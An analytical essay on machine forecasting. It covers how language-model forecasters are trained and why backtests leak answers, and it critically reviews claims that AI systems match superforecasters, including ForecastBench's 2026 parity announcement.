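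Lightning Rod trained Foresight-32B with a later method by Turtel and colleagues that turns real-world outcomes into training data at scale. The model scored 0.179 on Metaculus questions held out of training, while Qwen3-235B, a larger model given only a prompt, scored 0.211. It is hard to tell from this comparison how much the training added, because the scores come from two different models. Metaculus also cites Foresight-32B's first place on the sports questions of a live benchmark called Prophet Arena. Wars and negotiations seldom have the long records and frequent results that sports do.

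Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this event happen before this date?", with the Brier score as the reward. Its system first sends out research agents. When the question was whether the United States would attack Venezuela before 2026, they searched for information on the military build-up in the Caribbean, President Trump's statements and the health of the Venezuelan economy. The forecasting model then describes several scenarios for when the event will next occur, and a program uses them to calculate the probability that it happens before the deadline. For example, the model might give a 30 percent weight to a scenario in which an attack is imminent, with an 80 percent chance that it happens before the deadline, and a 70 percent weight to a long stand-off, with a 5 percent chance. The forecast would then be 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 27.5 percent.

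Thinking Machines reports that training raised the model's baseline score from 38.6 to 45.8 on questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament. The baseline score is logarithmic, and a constant forecast of 50 percent scores 0 while perfect foresight scores 100. The increase means that the average probability the model gave to the true outcome (the geometric mean) rose from about 65 to 69 percent, slightly ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. Without Mantic's research and scenario tools, training added only 3 points instead of 7.

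The test has a weakness because the training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, a span that includes the spring 2025 tournament. The test questions were new to the model, but training material from later in 2025 could have contained hints about how events that spring turned out.

| Project | Measured result | Live test |
|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues (2025) | Small models close to the previous generation of commercial ones | None known |
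| OpenForecaster | Better Brier score than a model 15 times its size | No |
| Foresight-32B | Brier score 0.179, against 0.211 for a larger untrained model | Yes, on sports |
| Mantic's gpt-oss-120b | Baseline score up from 38.6 to 45.8 | No |

Mantic performed strongly in live tournaments with off-the-shelf models, before this training. Its best combination of five forecasts, two from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, has also been tested only in backtests. Live evidence may come from Torchcast, a company whose system mixes its own trained models with commercial ones. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, Torchcast's three entries led an early ForecastBench ranking in July 2026, based on questions generated from data series. Torchcast keeps its design private, so outsiders can't tell how much of that lead comes from the training.

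## Why tests on past questions mislead

Most results for trained models come from backtests, as did several early claims that machines forecast as well as the best humans. Backtests are popular because they are fast. A builder who wants to know whether a new prompt improves a bot's forecast of a ceasefire in Ukraine by 30 June 2027 must wait until that day. In an afternoon, the same builder can score the bot on thousands of questions that platforms have already resolved, enough to detect small differences in Brier score.

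A backtest measures forecasting only if the bot does not already have the answers. Researchers call it leakage when the answer, or a hint of it, reaches the forecaster. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) collected the known ways this happens and looked for them in published tests.

### How answers get in

A model trained on news from late 2024 has learned who won that year's US presidential election. If researchers backtest it by asking it to forecast the result as if it were still 2023, a good score may reflect only memory. They therefore try to use questions that resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff.

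A model's training data may include information from after its published cutoff. Companies publish cutoffs to warn users that later information may be missing, and do not guarantee that none got in. A company may also keep training a model on newer material, such as users' ratings of its answers, after the main training ends. The August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o had an official cutoff of October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues asked it when President Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023, it answered that there was no public record of a meeting. They then told it that its cutoff was November 2023, and it gave the correct date, 15 November. The model may have guessed, since the press had already discussed a November visit in October. The safe limit is the model's release date, unless the company later adds recent facts to the model's standing instructions.

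Web searches can also reveal the answers to past questions, because pages change after publication. In the comments on *AI forecasting bots incoming*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, one reader described searching Google for "Israel attack on Iran" with results limited to before October 2023. The top result was dated 11 August 2022, but its text included updates from 19 April 2024. *AIA Forecaster* describes asking a search service for a chess player's ranking as of July 2024 and getting the current version of the player's Wikipedia page, which included results from December 2024 and from a tournament in 2025. Editors update pages on wars and peace processes in the same way.

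Some pages carry the wrong date. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese organisation of atomic-bomb survivors, and limited the results to January through September 2024. One result, dated 14 January, highlighted the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee did not announce until October.

Old pages can leak information about later events in a way no date filter can catch, because today's search engine decides which old pages come first. A search for "October 7" limited to before 2022 prominently ranked articles about conflict in the Middle East, although the date became famous only with the Hamas attack of 2023. A search under the same limit for "June 18", the date of the Battle of Waterloo, returned ordinary results about the date and did not bring up the battle. The writer Gwern Branwen, commenting on the LessWrong post, described how this could affect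 a forecast. Once Israel has attacked Iran, old articles that predicted an attack look prescient and rise in the rankings, while articles that argued the opposite sink or disappear. A model that reads the top ten results will then lean toward predicting the attack, even though none of them reports it.

The choice of questions can also reveal the answers, because a backtest includes only questions that have resolved. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher used the question in a 2025 backtest. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster that knows the date of the test can deduce that the answer is No. The 2024 test by Halawi and colleagues included the reverse case, a question on whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. The dataset held only questions that had resolved by January 2024, and a No could not have been certain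 until 2036, so the answer had to be Yes. Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8 percent of that dataset and at least 10 percent of another. The flaw can only have helped the machine, so it doesn't undermine Halawi's finding that the system trailed the crowd.

Tests are especially misleading when researchers write the questions from old news stories, because a question about an oddly specific event suggests that the event took place. One dataset asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a particular street in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would have asked beforehand. Paleka and colleagues judged that over 90 percent of the dataset was too specific. To measure the effect, they trained a small language model from 2021 on such questions without giving it any news. It answered up to 80 percent of four-choice questions correctly, compared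 with 25 percent for guessing. On yes-or-no questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, where guessing gets 50 percent, the same method reached only 55 and 59 percent.

### Luck that looks like skill

A backtest can mislead even if no information about the outcomes leaks to the model, because questions from the same period often depend on the same few events. In September 2024, for example, the answers to many political questions about 2025 depended on who would win the US election. An honest forecaster would average over both outcomes, but a reckless one who assumed a winner would be right half the time and score very well on those questions by luck.

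Paleka and colleagues use coins to show how a test on past questions can reward overconfidence. A hidden fair toss decides whether every coin in a series has a two-thirds or a one-third chance of landing heads. Before any coin lands, the best forecast for each is therefore 50 percent. Under the logarithmic score, where higher is better, that forecast earns an average of −0.69 per coin either way. A forecast of 67 percent heads for every coin earns −0.64 if the coins favour heads and −0.87 if they favour tails. If one competitor forecasts 67 percent heads throughout and another forecasts 67 percent tails, one of them will almost certainly beat the 50 percent forecaster over a long enough series. A leaderboard that compares many bots over a single period can therefore rank an overconfident one first. Testing on several separate periods reduces the problem, provided that the simulated forecast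 date changes too. It isn't clear whether current models make such bets.

The review offers no proof that fixing these flaws would lower any published score, as its authors acknowledge. It shows that systems could have exploited the flaws, which is a reason to distrust a claim of human-level forecasting but does not refute it.

### Telling a model to forget

Limiting a test to events after the cutoff leaves few questions, so some researchers use older questions and instruct the model to ignore everything after a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do this.

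The researchers tested nine models, with training cutoffs between April 2024 and January 2025, on 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus tournaments. About 200 of the questions had resolved before the earliest cutoff, so every model could have learned the answers in training. The other 276 had resolved after the latest cutoff, so no model should have. The researchers ran the models with and without an instruction to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. If the instruction made the models behave as if they knew nothing after that date, they would do equally badly on both sets.

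The models' average Brier score was 0.11 on the questions they could have learned about and 0.24 on the others, barely better than always answering 50 percent. The instruction closed 48 percent of this gap and left 52 percent, or roughly 0.07 Brier points. The 52 percent is a share of the original gap, not a difference between scores, although people sometimes quote the result as "a 52 percent Brier gap".

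The evidence suggests that the models did not do worse on newer questions simply because those questions were harder. Human forecasts from each question's first two weeks scored almost the same on both sets, 0.232 on the older and 0.243 on the newer. Accuracy also fell at a different time for each model. GPT-5.1's Brier scores worsened by about 0.13 after its September 2024 cutoff, and DeepSeek-V3.2's worsened by about 0.17 after its cutoff around the turn of the year. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, between the two cutoffs, DeepSeek did better, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204. On questions too recent for either model, GPT-5.1 did slightly better.

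Geopolitical questions leaked the most. The instruction closed 91 percent of the gap on business questions but only 33 percent on politics and geopolitics, probably because wars and elections get so much coverage that models learn their outcomes thoroughly. One question asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023. Gemini 2.5 Flash, told to use nothing from after 2022, answered 100 percent and explained that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had ratified the accession, which they did in March 2023.

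Another of the paper's examples is weaker. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 4 percent chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024. Li and colleagues attribute this forecast to memory, but a forecaster with no knowledge of 2023 could easily have given the same number. They contrast it with a 45 percent forecast for a ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon by January 2025, which they present as a case where the model did not know the outcome. But that ceasefire began in November 2024, before the model's stated cutoff.

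Having the models reason step by step changed little. Models trained to reason at length had a larger remaining gap than the others (0.086 against 0.064), although 98.8 percent of their written reasoning did not mention later events. Reading a model's reasoning is therefore a poor way to check for leakage. The experiment tested only prompt instructions, and it is not evidence against backtests on questions that resolved well after the cutoff.

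### Twelve models against a crowd

One of the first claims of human-level forecasting came from a test on questions whose outcomes were still unknown, not from a backtest. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) tested twelve language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, on 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament. The questions ran from October 2023 to January 2024, and many concerned the war in Gaza, such as whether Hamas would lose control of the territory before 2024. Each model answered three times within 48 hours of a question's opening. The median of the models' forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.20. The median human forecast, from a tournament with 925 participants, scored 0.19, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.85).

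This design rules out leakage, and the team had registered its main analysis in advance, but the study used too few questions. The published standard deviations imply a margin of error of about 0.08 either way on the difference between the two scores. The human crowd was only 0.06 better than a constant forecast of 50 percent, so the study could not have detected the difference even if the crowd had been much better than the models. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) makes the same criticism and cites a calculation in which a forecaster with noisy probabilities beats a perfect one in 24 percent of 50-question tournaments.

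Schoenegger and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which counted two scores as equal if they differed by less than 0.081. FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* points out that a constant forecast of 50 percent, which scores 0.25, would count as equal to the human crowd under this test. FutureSearch disclosed that it sells forecasting and would lose business if simple systems were superhuman, but this doesn't affect the arithmetic. Schoenegger and colleagues had labelled the test exploratory and acknowledged that the 0.081 limit was wide.

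The human benchmark was also weaker than it sounds, because the team recorded the crowd's forecast within about two days of each question's opening, which left people little time to research or update. The models were also handicapped, since nine of the twelve had no internet access. The study did establish that the median of these mostly offline models beat a constant 50 percent forecast (p = 0.026), but it gives no good reason to think that they matched the crowd, let alone superforecasters.

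### The FiveThirtyNine claim

In September 2024, Phan, Zeng and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, announced a bot called FiveThirtyNine in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*. They built it on GPT-4o with little more than a long prompt. The bot searched for news, summarised the facts, weighed reasons for and against, and adjusted its first probability after a check. The team called it superhuman because, they argued, crowds of forecasters beat almost every individual and the bot did about as well as the Metaculus crowd.

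The evidence was a backtest on 177 Metaculus questions that had resolved after October 2023, GPT-4o's stated cutoff. The bot's accuracy, as the team measured it, was 87.7 percent and the crowd's was 87.0 percent, a difference of about one question. On Brier scores, the bot trailed at first, with 0.0999 against the crowd's 0.0952. Platt scaling, the correction that stretches or shrinks forecasts, brought the bot to 0.0934. The team didn't apply the same correction to the crowd's forecasts, which might also have improved. In any case, a lead of 0.0018 on 177 questions is far too small to show that the bot was better than the crowd.

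Critics quickly found likely leaks. A reader checking this backtest, which included a question on whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024, found the article on Israel and Iran that contained updates from 2024. The reader first thought the bot's code ignored such updates, then corrected the comment because the code does look for tags showing when a page last changed. Those tags may be unreliable, and they don't address search rankings.

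Danny Halawi, who had led the 2024 study of the GPT-4 scaffold, then ran FiveThirtyNine's code on 324 new questions that opened after November 2023. *AI forecasting bots incoming* quotes his results, in which the bot scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141. The new questions were harder for both, but the bot's score worsened by about 0.10 and the crowd's by less than 0.05. Halawi also found that GPT-4o could correctly state that Mike Johnson had replaced Kevin McCarthy as speaker of the US House of Representatives, a late October 2023 event that one of the Metaculus questions asked about.

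Halawi's test is strong evidence against the claim because it used the same models, prompts and search, but it does not show which flaw inflated the original score. Halawi published only a short thread, and a commenter reasonably asked for someone else to repeat the test. The bot also had more obvious faults. When one user asked for the chance that Iran would have a nuclear weapon before 2030, 2040 and 2050, it answered 35, 30 and 30 percent. The chance cannot fall with a later deadline, because any weapon built before 2030 is also built before 2040.

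### Bridgewater's forecaster

The strongest claim based on a backtest came in November 2025 from the investment firm Bridgewater. In its system, described in *AIA Forecaster*, ten agents each search the news and make a forecast. A supervisor model then looks for disagreements among them, such as over the right base rate, and runs its own searches to settle them. If it reports high confidence in its revised forecast, that forecast replaces the average of the ten. Platt scaling with a fixed factor of √3 then pushes the result away from 50 percent, so 70 percent becomes 81 percent.

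The team tested it on 498 questions from the July 2024 round of ForecastBench, for which superforecasters had also given forecasts:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One agent | 0.1182 |
| Average of ten agents | 0.1140 |
| With the supervisor | 0.1125 |
| Full system, after Platt scaling | 0.1076 |
| Median of the superforecasters | 0.1110 |

The difference between the full system and the superforecasters could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). On a second set of 602 questions, the system scored 0.1099 and the superforecasters 0.1152 (p = 0.09). The report describes the second set as an updated snapshot of the benchmark, so it probably shares many questions with the original and doesn't independently confirm the result.

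The system beats the superforecasters only after Platt scaling, so it is open to the same complaint that critics made about FiveThirtyNine. In response, Bridgewater's researchers applied the same correction to the superforecasters, and their system still came out ahead, even with the scaling factor that suited the superforecasters best. They had also taken their scaling factor, √3, from earlier theoretical work instead of tuning it to the test.

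The researchers also tried to measure leakage. A language model read 4,411 search results and flagged 236 that seemed to reveal later events. The researchers then checked 502 results by hand to see how accurate the flags were. Only 16 of the 81 flagged results in that sample, or 20 percent, were real leaks. The model missed another 9, so it caught 64 percent of the leaks in the sample. Applying these rates to the full set gives about 47 real leaks among the 236 flags and another 26 that the model missed, for a total of 73, or 1.65 percent of the search results.

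The researchers then scored a simpler version of the system under two harsh assumptions. Its Brier score rose from 0.1159 to 0.1161 when they removed every flagged response, and to 0.1166 when they replaced the forecast with 50 percent on every question with five or more flags. Both changes are far smaller than the system's lead over other machines, though the larger one is a fifth of its lead over the superforecasters.

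A forecast draws on many search results, so the share of affected questions can be much higher than 1.65 percent. For example, when the team tried OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on a separate set of market questions, the model appeared to beat every other. The audit showed that about 17 percent of its news queries had leaked, which affected 57 percent of the questions, and the team threw out the result. The audit looks for statements that reveal the future, so it would miss old articles that rank highly because they proved right.

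A smaller doubt concerns OpenAI's o3, the model behind the main results. The report gives its cutoff as May 2024 in one place and October 2023 in another. Both dates are before July 2024, when the simulated forecasts began, but OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, after many of the questions had resolved. A test that followed the strict rule of using only events after the model's release would have excluded those questions.

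To avoid leakage altogether, the team also ran the system on open prediction markets in August 2025. By 26 August, 64 of the questions it forecast had closed. On these, the system scored 0.1002 and the market prices 0.1111, but the sample is too small to separate them. Without search, the system scored 0.3609, worse than guessing 50 percent every time, which shows that its live searches found useful news. The test provides little evidence about parity with superforecasters, since none took part and the markets all closed within days. The backtest remains good evidence that the system was far better than the machines of 2024, but weaker evidence that it had caught up with the best humans.

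### What backtests are still good for

Backtests are still useful for development. When a builder compares two prompts using the same model and the same stored search results, most leaks should help both versions about equally. That assumption is less safe when the models differ, as the gpt-oss-120b example shows.

Builders can also make backtests more reliable. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions whose answers could have been confirmed by the time of the test, whatever the outcome, and leaving a gap of a few months after the model's stated cutoff. For search, they suggest sources with reliable dates or a stored collection of pages from the period. They also suggest a simple keyword search or an older ranking model, which would not reflect later events but might find worse articles. Questions about a sudden event, such as the war on Iran that began in February 2026, can also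 help if the event came after every tested model's cutoff.

But the supply of clean questions is shrinking. Companies release models sooner after their cutoffs and replace them faster, so the newest and best models have the fewest usable questions. Those questions also resolve within a few weeks, and success on them may not carry over to forecasts a year ahead. Comparing several models is harder still, because every question must be newer than the latest cutoff among them. If companies begin to update models continuously, backtesting may become impossible.

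Live questions avoid all of these leaks because their outcomes have not happened when the forecasts are made. After the FiveThirtyNine announcement, Metaculus staff invited the team to enter the bot in their live tournament and offered to pay for running it. ForecastBench starts a new round every two weeks and updates its leaderboard nightly as questions resolve, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. Live tests take months to produce results, and they produce fewer than a large backtest. Those results can also be correlated, since dozens of questions open in the same autumn may depend on one election or one war.

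## ForecastBench: machines against a 2024 panel of superforecasters

ForecastBench uses only live questions, and it is the only active benchmark that compares machines with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute maintains it, and Tetlock, who co-led the Good Judgment Project, is one of its designers. In July 2026 the institute announced that the best machines had probably reached parity with superforecasters. But the superforecasters had made their forecasts two years earlier, so the claim depends on a statistical method for comparing people and machines that answered different questions.

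### Rounds, questions and rankings

Each fortnightly round contains 500 questions, half dataset questions and half market questions. A program writes the dataset questions by filling templates with public data from Yahoo Finance, Wikipedia, the economic databases FRED and DBnomics, and ACLED, which records political violence and protests around the world. For example, one question in the round of 28 September 2025 was whether ACLED would count more riots in the Philippines in the 30 days before 27 December than in an average 30-day period of the previous year. Forecasters see a recent value of the relevant figure and give probabilities for up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead.

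Market questions come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Forecasters give one forecast per question and see the platform's price from ten days before the deadline. One question in the same round was whether hostilities between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 uniformed casualties between 2 June and 30 September.

The institute averages a forecaster's results on the two kinds of question with equal weight. It ran two main leaderboards from October 2025, one for plain language models and a "tournament" one that allows any tools, training or scaffold. The comparison with superforecasters in July 2026 uses the tournament leaderboard.

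A new system appears on the leaderboard 50 days after its first forecasts. By then its one-week and one-month dataset forecasts have come due, along with some of its market questions. The institute chose this wait after studying how fast the rankings settle, though they do not settle completely. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a forum post that reanalyses the benchmark's public data, cites the institute's finding that on market questions, after 50 days, about 70 percent of the top quarter of entries keep their place in it. A preliminary leaderboard ranks systems sooner, usually after about ten days, but only on dataset questions.

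### The panel and the first result

The human baseline comes from one exercise in July 2024, which Karger and colleagues describe in the original paper. They recruited 39 superforecasters for nine days and drew 200 questions from that month's round, 90 market questions and 110 dataset questions. Each superforecaster first answered 20 random questions alone. About halfway through, the researchers began a group stage in which the superforecasters could read each other's forecasts and reasons, discuss every question and answer extra ones. An average of eight superforecasters, and never fewer than three, answered each question, so each person answered about 41 questions on average. The institute uses the median forecast on each question as the panel's answer.

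The researchers also surveyed 500 members of the public, who each spent an hour on 20 questions. Machines answered the same questions at the same time, so this first comparison needed no adjustment. Brier scores were as follows:

| Forecaster | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| General public (median) | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
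| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best machine | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |

The superforecasters' lead over both the public and the machine was statistically significant (p < 0.001). Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best of dozens of model and prompt combinations, and picking the best should have made its result look stronger than it was, but it still beat the superforecasters on only 31 percent of the questions. The panel scores 0.096 here and about 0.111 in Bridgewater's analysis because the overall column gives the 76 market forecasts the same total weight as the 422 dataset forecasts, while Bridgewater weighted all 498 equally.

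Some market questions had not resolved by the time of the paper. For these, Karger and colleagues scored each forecast by its distance from the platform's latest crowd forecast, so the market column partly measures agreement with the crowd.

The original benchmark also tested machines on pairs of events, such as whether both of two things would happen. The best machine scored 0.130 on these questions, worse than the 0.076 obtained by multiplying the superforecasters' separate forecasts for each event. Multiplying ignores any link between the events, so it probably understates how well the superforecasters could have done.

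### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

The panel answered its questions once, but new models come out every few months and answer new questions. By October 2025, the leading model, GPT-4.5, had answered none of the panel's questions. The institute therefore estimates how difficult each question was and subtracts that difficulty from every forecaster's score. It calls the result the difficulty-adjusted Brier score.

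For a market question on the tournament leaderboard, the difficulty is the Brier score of the platform's price on the day the forecasts were due. If the price was 30 percent and the event happened, the difficulty is (0.3 − 1)², or 0.49. A forecaster who said 40 percent scores 0.36, which is better than the price, and gets an adjusted score of 0.36 − 0.49, or −0.13.

Dominus worked through the panel's figures as of August 2026, when 57 of its market questions had resolved. The panel's average Brier score on them was 0.0830 and the market price's was 0.1003, so the panel's adjusted score is −0.0173. The institute then adds 0.0769, the average difficulty of all the market questions in the benchmark, to return to a familiar scale, which gives 0.0596.

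The last step turns this number into the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, introduced in March 2026 because readers found squared probabilities hard to understand:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

The square root of 0.0596 is 0.244, so the panel's index is 100 × (1 − 0.244), or about 75.6. Someone who gave a 75.6 percent chance to every event that happened and a 24.4 percent chance to every event that didn't would have the same index. The index is not the share of questions a forecaster got right.

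Kučinskas and colleagues wrote that the index, like the Brier score, is strictly proper. After a reader pointed out that it isn't, the Forecasting Research Institute published a correction. On a single question the index is 100 × (1 − |*f* − *o*|), so a forecaster can raise their expected index by exaggerating. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70 percent chance can expect an index of 58 by forecasting 70 percent, but an index of 70 by forecasting 100 percent. This does not affect the institute's rankings, because the institute averages the Brier scores before taking the square root, and a lower average always gives a higher index.

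The index can also change when no forecast has. The panel's index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although its adjusted score stayed at −0.0173. The average difficulty that the institute adds back had risen by 37 percent as new questions resolved. Indexes from different months therefore cannot be compared.

Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from the forecasters' own results. It uses a method called two-way fixed effects, which treats each Brier score as a sum:

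score = question difficulty + forecaster effect + noise

A computer finds the question difficulties and forecaster effects that best fit all the scores. Forecasters who took part in more than one round make scores from different rounds comparable. Suppose the panel beat machine A by 0.030 on the 2024 questions, machine B beat A by 0.020 in a 2025 round, and a new system beat B by 0.015 in a 2026 round. The new system would then be 0.035 ahead of A and 0.005 ahead of the panel, although it and the panel never answered the same question.

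An error in any link carries through to the end of the chain. Machine A was not trained on anything after its knowledge cutoff, so it may forecast worse in 2025 than it did in 2024. If 0.010 of B's lead came from that decline, the new system is actually 0.005 behind the panel. The institute limits this effect by leaving a model out of the difficulty estimates once it is more than a year past its cutoff, but this adds links to the chain.

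The institute tested the method on simulated forecasters whose true skill it knew. According to Dominus, the difficulty-adjusted ranking correlated at 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for plain Brier scores. Dominus also looked for bias in the market adjustment, which assumes that if a question adds 0.10 to the market price's error, it adds 0.10 to every forecaster's error. For the average forecaster it adds only about 0.067, so forecasters look better than they should on questions that the market found hard. The panel does not seem to have gained from this, since correcting for its mix of questions moves its adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

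### How the gap closed

The Forecasting Research Institute first published adjusted scores in its October 2025 update to the benchmark. The superforecasters scored 0.081, which differs from the 0.096 in the original paper because of the new method and newly resolved questions. GPT-4.5 scored 0.101. The panel's score was 68 percent of the way from that of a constant 50 percent forecast to that of perfect foresight, and GPT-4.5's was 60 percent of the way. GPT-4, released two years before GPT-4.5, scored 0.131, so GPT-4.5 trailed the superforecasters by less than it led GPT-4. The public's median forecast, which had ranked second to the superforecasters a year earlier, fell to 22nd place.

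These machines were plain models without access to news, and GPT-4.5 did well on market questions mainly by repeating the prices in its prompt. That month the institute opened the tournament to outside teams with their own scaffolds. Bastani and colleagues reported that by January 2026 Cassi's system and a preview of xAI's Grok 4.20 shared second place, 0.017 Brier points behind the superforecasters. The gap was the same in March, when the panel scored 0.086 and the two machines scored 0.103 (70.6 and 67.9 on the new index). Kučinskas and colleagues judged this gap equal to a little over a year of progress at the recent rate.

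In the spring, results differed between the two kinds of question. Four Google DeepMind entries ranked above the panel on the preliminary leaderboard in March, and some commentators concluded that machines had caught up. By mid-April, as more questions resolved, three of the four had fallen below the panel. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, published that month, called the episode noise in a small sample. On market questions, the panel still led the nearest machine by 80.3 to 75.8.

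Good Judgment converted those figures back to Brier scores of 0.039 and 0.059 and concluded that the machine's error was about 50 percent larger. The gap of 0.020 is sound, but the percentage depends on the average difficulty that the institute adds to both scores. With August's average difficulty, the same gap would have made the machine's error 33 percent larger than the superforecasters'.

Machine forecasters matched the superforecaster panel on dataset questions in May. On market questions, Cassi's newest entry first passed the panel on 29 June, and by August it led by 76.6 to 75.6. The institute announced parity on 16 July, sooner than its trend lines had projected. It said systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, with Cassi's ranked highest. Another 17 entries ranked above the panel on the preliminary leaderboard.

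Market questions carried more weight in the announcement than dataset questions. Dataset questions largely require looking up figures and working out base rates, which suits a language model, whereas many market questions require judgement about events without a close precedent. For that reason, the institute had regarded market questions as in some ways the better test of human-like skill.

### What a p-value of 0.41 can show

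The institute used a bootstrap to test the hypothesis that each leading system was as accurate as the panel. A bootstrap draws thousands of random samples from the results to estimate how much the gap varies by luck. Cassi's one-sided p-value was 0.41, meaning that if Cassi and the panel were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap at least as large in the same direction about 41 percent of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's two entries and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's.

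None of these results justifies rejecting equality, but a test on too few questions could have given the same answer even if the panel were better. On the market questions, Dominus's separate bootstrap of the adjusted scores gives a 95 percent confidence interval of −0.0354 to −0.0016 for the panel's score of −0.0173, and −0.0403 to −0.0055 for Cassi's score of −0.0220. Cassi is ahead by 0.0047, but the two answered different questions, so their uncertainties combine and the margin of error on the difference is roughly 0.024 either way. Cassi could be anywhere from 0.029 better than the panel to 0.020 worse. A deficit of 0.020 is as large as the overall gap in October 2025, when the institute reported that superforecasters still outperformed every machine.

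More forecasts from Cassi would hardly reduce the uncertainty. The panel alone contributes about 0.017, based on 57 resolved questions, and at most 33 more can resolve. The panel's 521 resolved forecasts on dataset questions cover only about 110 different questions, each counted once for each date.

The market data would also fail an equivalence test like the one Schoenegger and colleagues ran if the limit were as strict as 0.01, because the margin of error alone is about 0.024.

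The 17 entries above the panel on the preliminary leaderboard are not 17 separate confirmations, because the institute measured all of them against the same panel score. If the chain of comparisons makes the 2024 panel look 0.01 worse than it was, every machine gains 0.01 on it. Resampling the questions does not reveal this error. The institute lists it as a separate caveat and warns that the extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable with time. The top entry on a long leaderboard has also usually benefited from luck, and the tournament leaderboard had 273 entries by August.

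The institute was open about most of this. In its July announcement, it noted that the confidence intervals overlap substantially, that the results may shift as questions resolve, and that the results fit parity better than a machine lead. Some readers have kept to that interpretation. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who now works with an AI forecasting company, takes parity to mean "statistically indistinguishable" and thinks the machines are close to human performance. A year earlier, de Neufville had argued that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. Others have gone further than the institute. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) cites the July announcement and writes that machines now "equal or beat" the best humans on traditional questions. The announcement supports "equal" only loosely and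 does not support "beat".

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment responded to the announcement eight days later with *Not So Fast*. The company sells forecasts by professional superforecasters to governments and businesses, so it has a commercial reason to play down the machines' results. Its arguments still deserve an answer, and readers can check most of them against the institute's documents.

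The first objection is that the machines improve every month while the human forecasts date from July 2024. The institute agrees that the panel is old, but age alone does not make a forecast worse, and the adjustment is meant to account for the change in questions. A bigger concern is that a long chain of comparisons connects the panel to today's machines. The panel also may not show how superforecasters would perform now, because the best model in 2024 was no better than the median public forecast, and a superforecaster in 2026 can consult much stronger models.

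Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked "largely alone, with minimal updating", and in April it wrote that they had not worked in teams at all. The later claim leaves out the group stage, which took up about half of the nine days. But that stage was only a few days of comments among eight or so people who happened to answer the same question, whereas the Good Judgment Project had standing teams. The company says even its most basic commissions use at least 16 superforecasters per question, along with structured aggregation and red teams that look for flaws in the forecast. The institute took a plain median, without the weighting and extremizing that accounted for much of the project's success. The panel therefore probably did worse than superforecasters can at their best, though nobody has measured by how much.

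The complaint that superforecasters could not update their forecasts is weaker as a charge of unfairness, because ForecastBench also scores every machine on a single forecast. Superforecasters in the original tournament gained a lot from frequent revision, but a machine can also rerun its forecast every morning. Allowing updates might favor either side, and ForecastBench cannot show which.

One objection is that the comparison favored the superforecasters. When the Forecasting Research Institute published its October 2025 results, a reader complained that it had compared a single model with the median of a crowd, which usually beats most of the crowd's members. It would be fairer to compare one model with one superforecaster, or a crowd with a crowd. The complaint was reasonable for GPT-4.5, but it applies less to the systems of 2026, since Cassi combines several models and xAI averaged eight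 forecasts.

The dispute over the questions is harder to settle. Good Judgment takes its topics from decision-makers, who want to know about new crises and situations with little data, and it argues that most ForecastBench questions are about other things. It says nobody would hire superforecasters to predict next month's temperature in a city, because meteorologists have models for that. It also says the sources and templates of the dataset questions are now public, so developers can prepare for them in a way the 2024 panel could not. Good Judgment describes even some of the market questions, which the institute emphasized, as dataset questions "in market clothing". Examples include whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

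The label does cover a mixture of questions. But Good Judgment made the same point about market questions in April, in a post that also called them the category closest to its clients' needs and stressed the superforecasters' lead on them. If results on that mixture counted in the panel's favour in April, they cannot be dismissed in July because a machine has moved ahead. The objection does show that an overall ForecastBench score is a poor guide to performance on any one kind of question, including the wars and negotiations that most concern governments.

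Good Judgment also has good grounds for its point about time horizons, because most of the questions resolved so far are short-term. The panel forecast up to ten years ahead, but its three-year forecasts do not come due until July 2027, so its record on dataset questions covers a year or less. ForecastBench also has only yes-or-no questions, while many clients want a range, such as for the price of oil.

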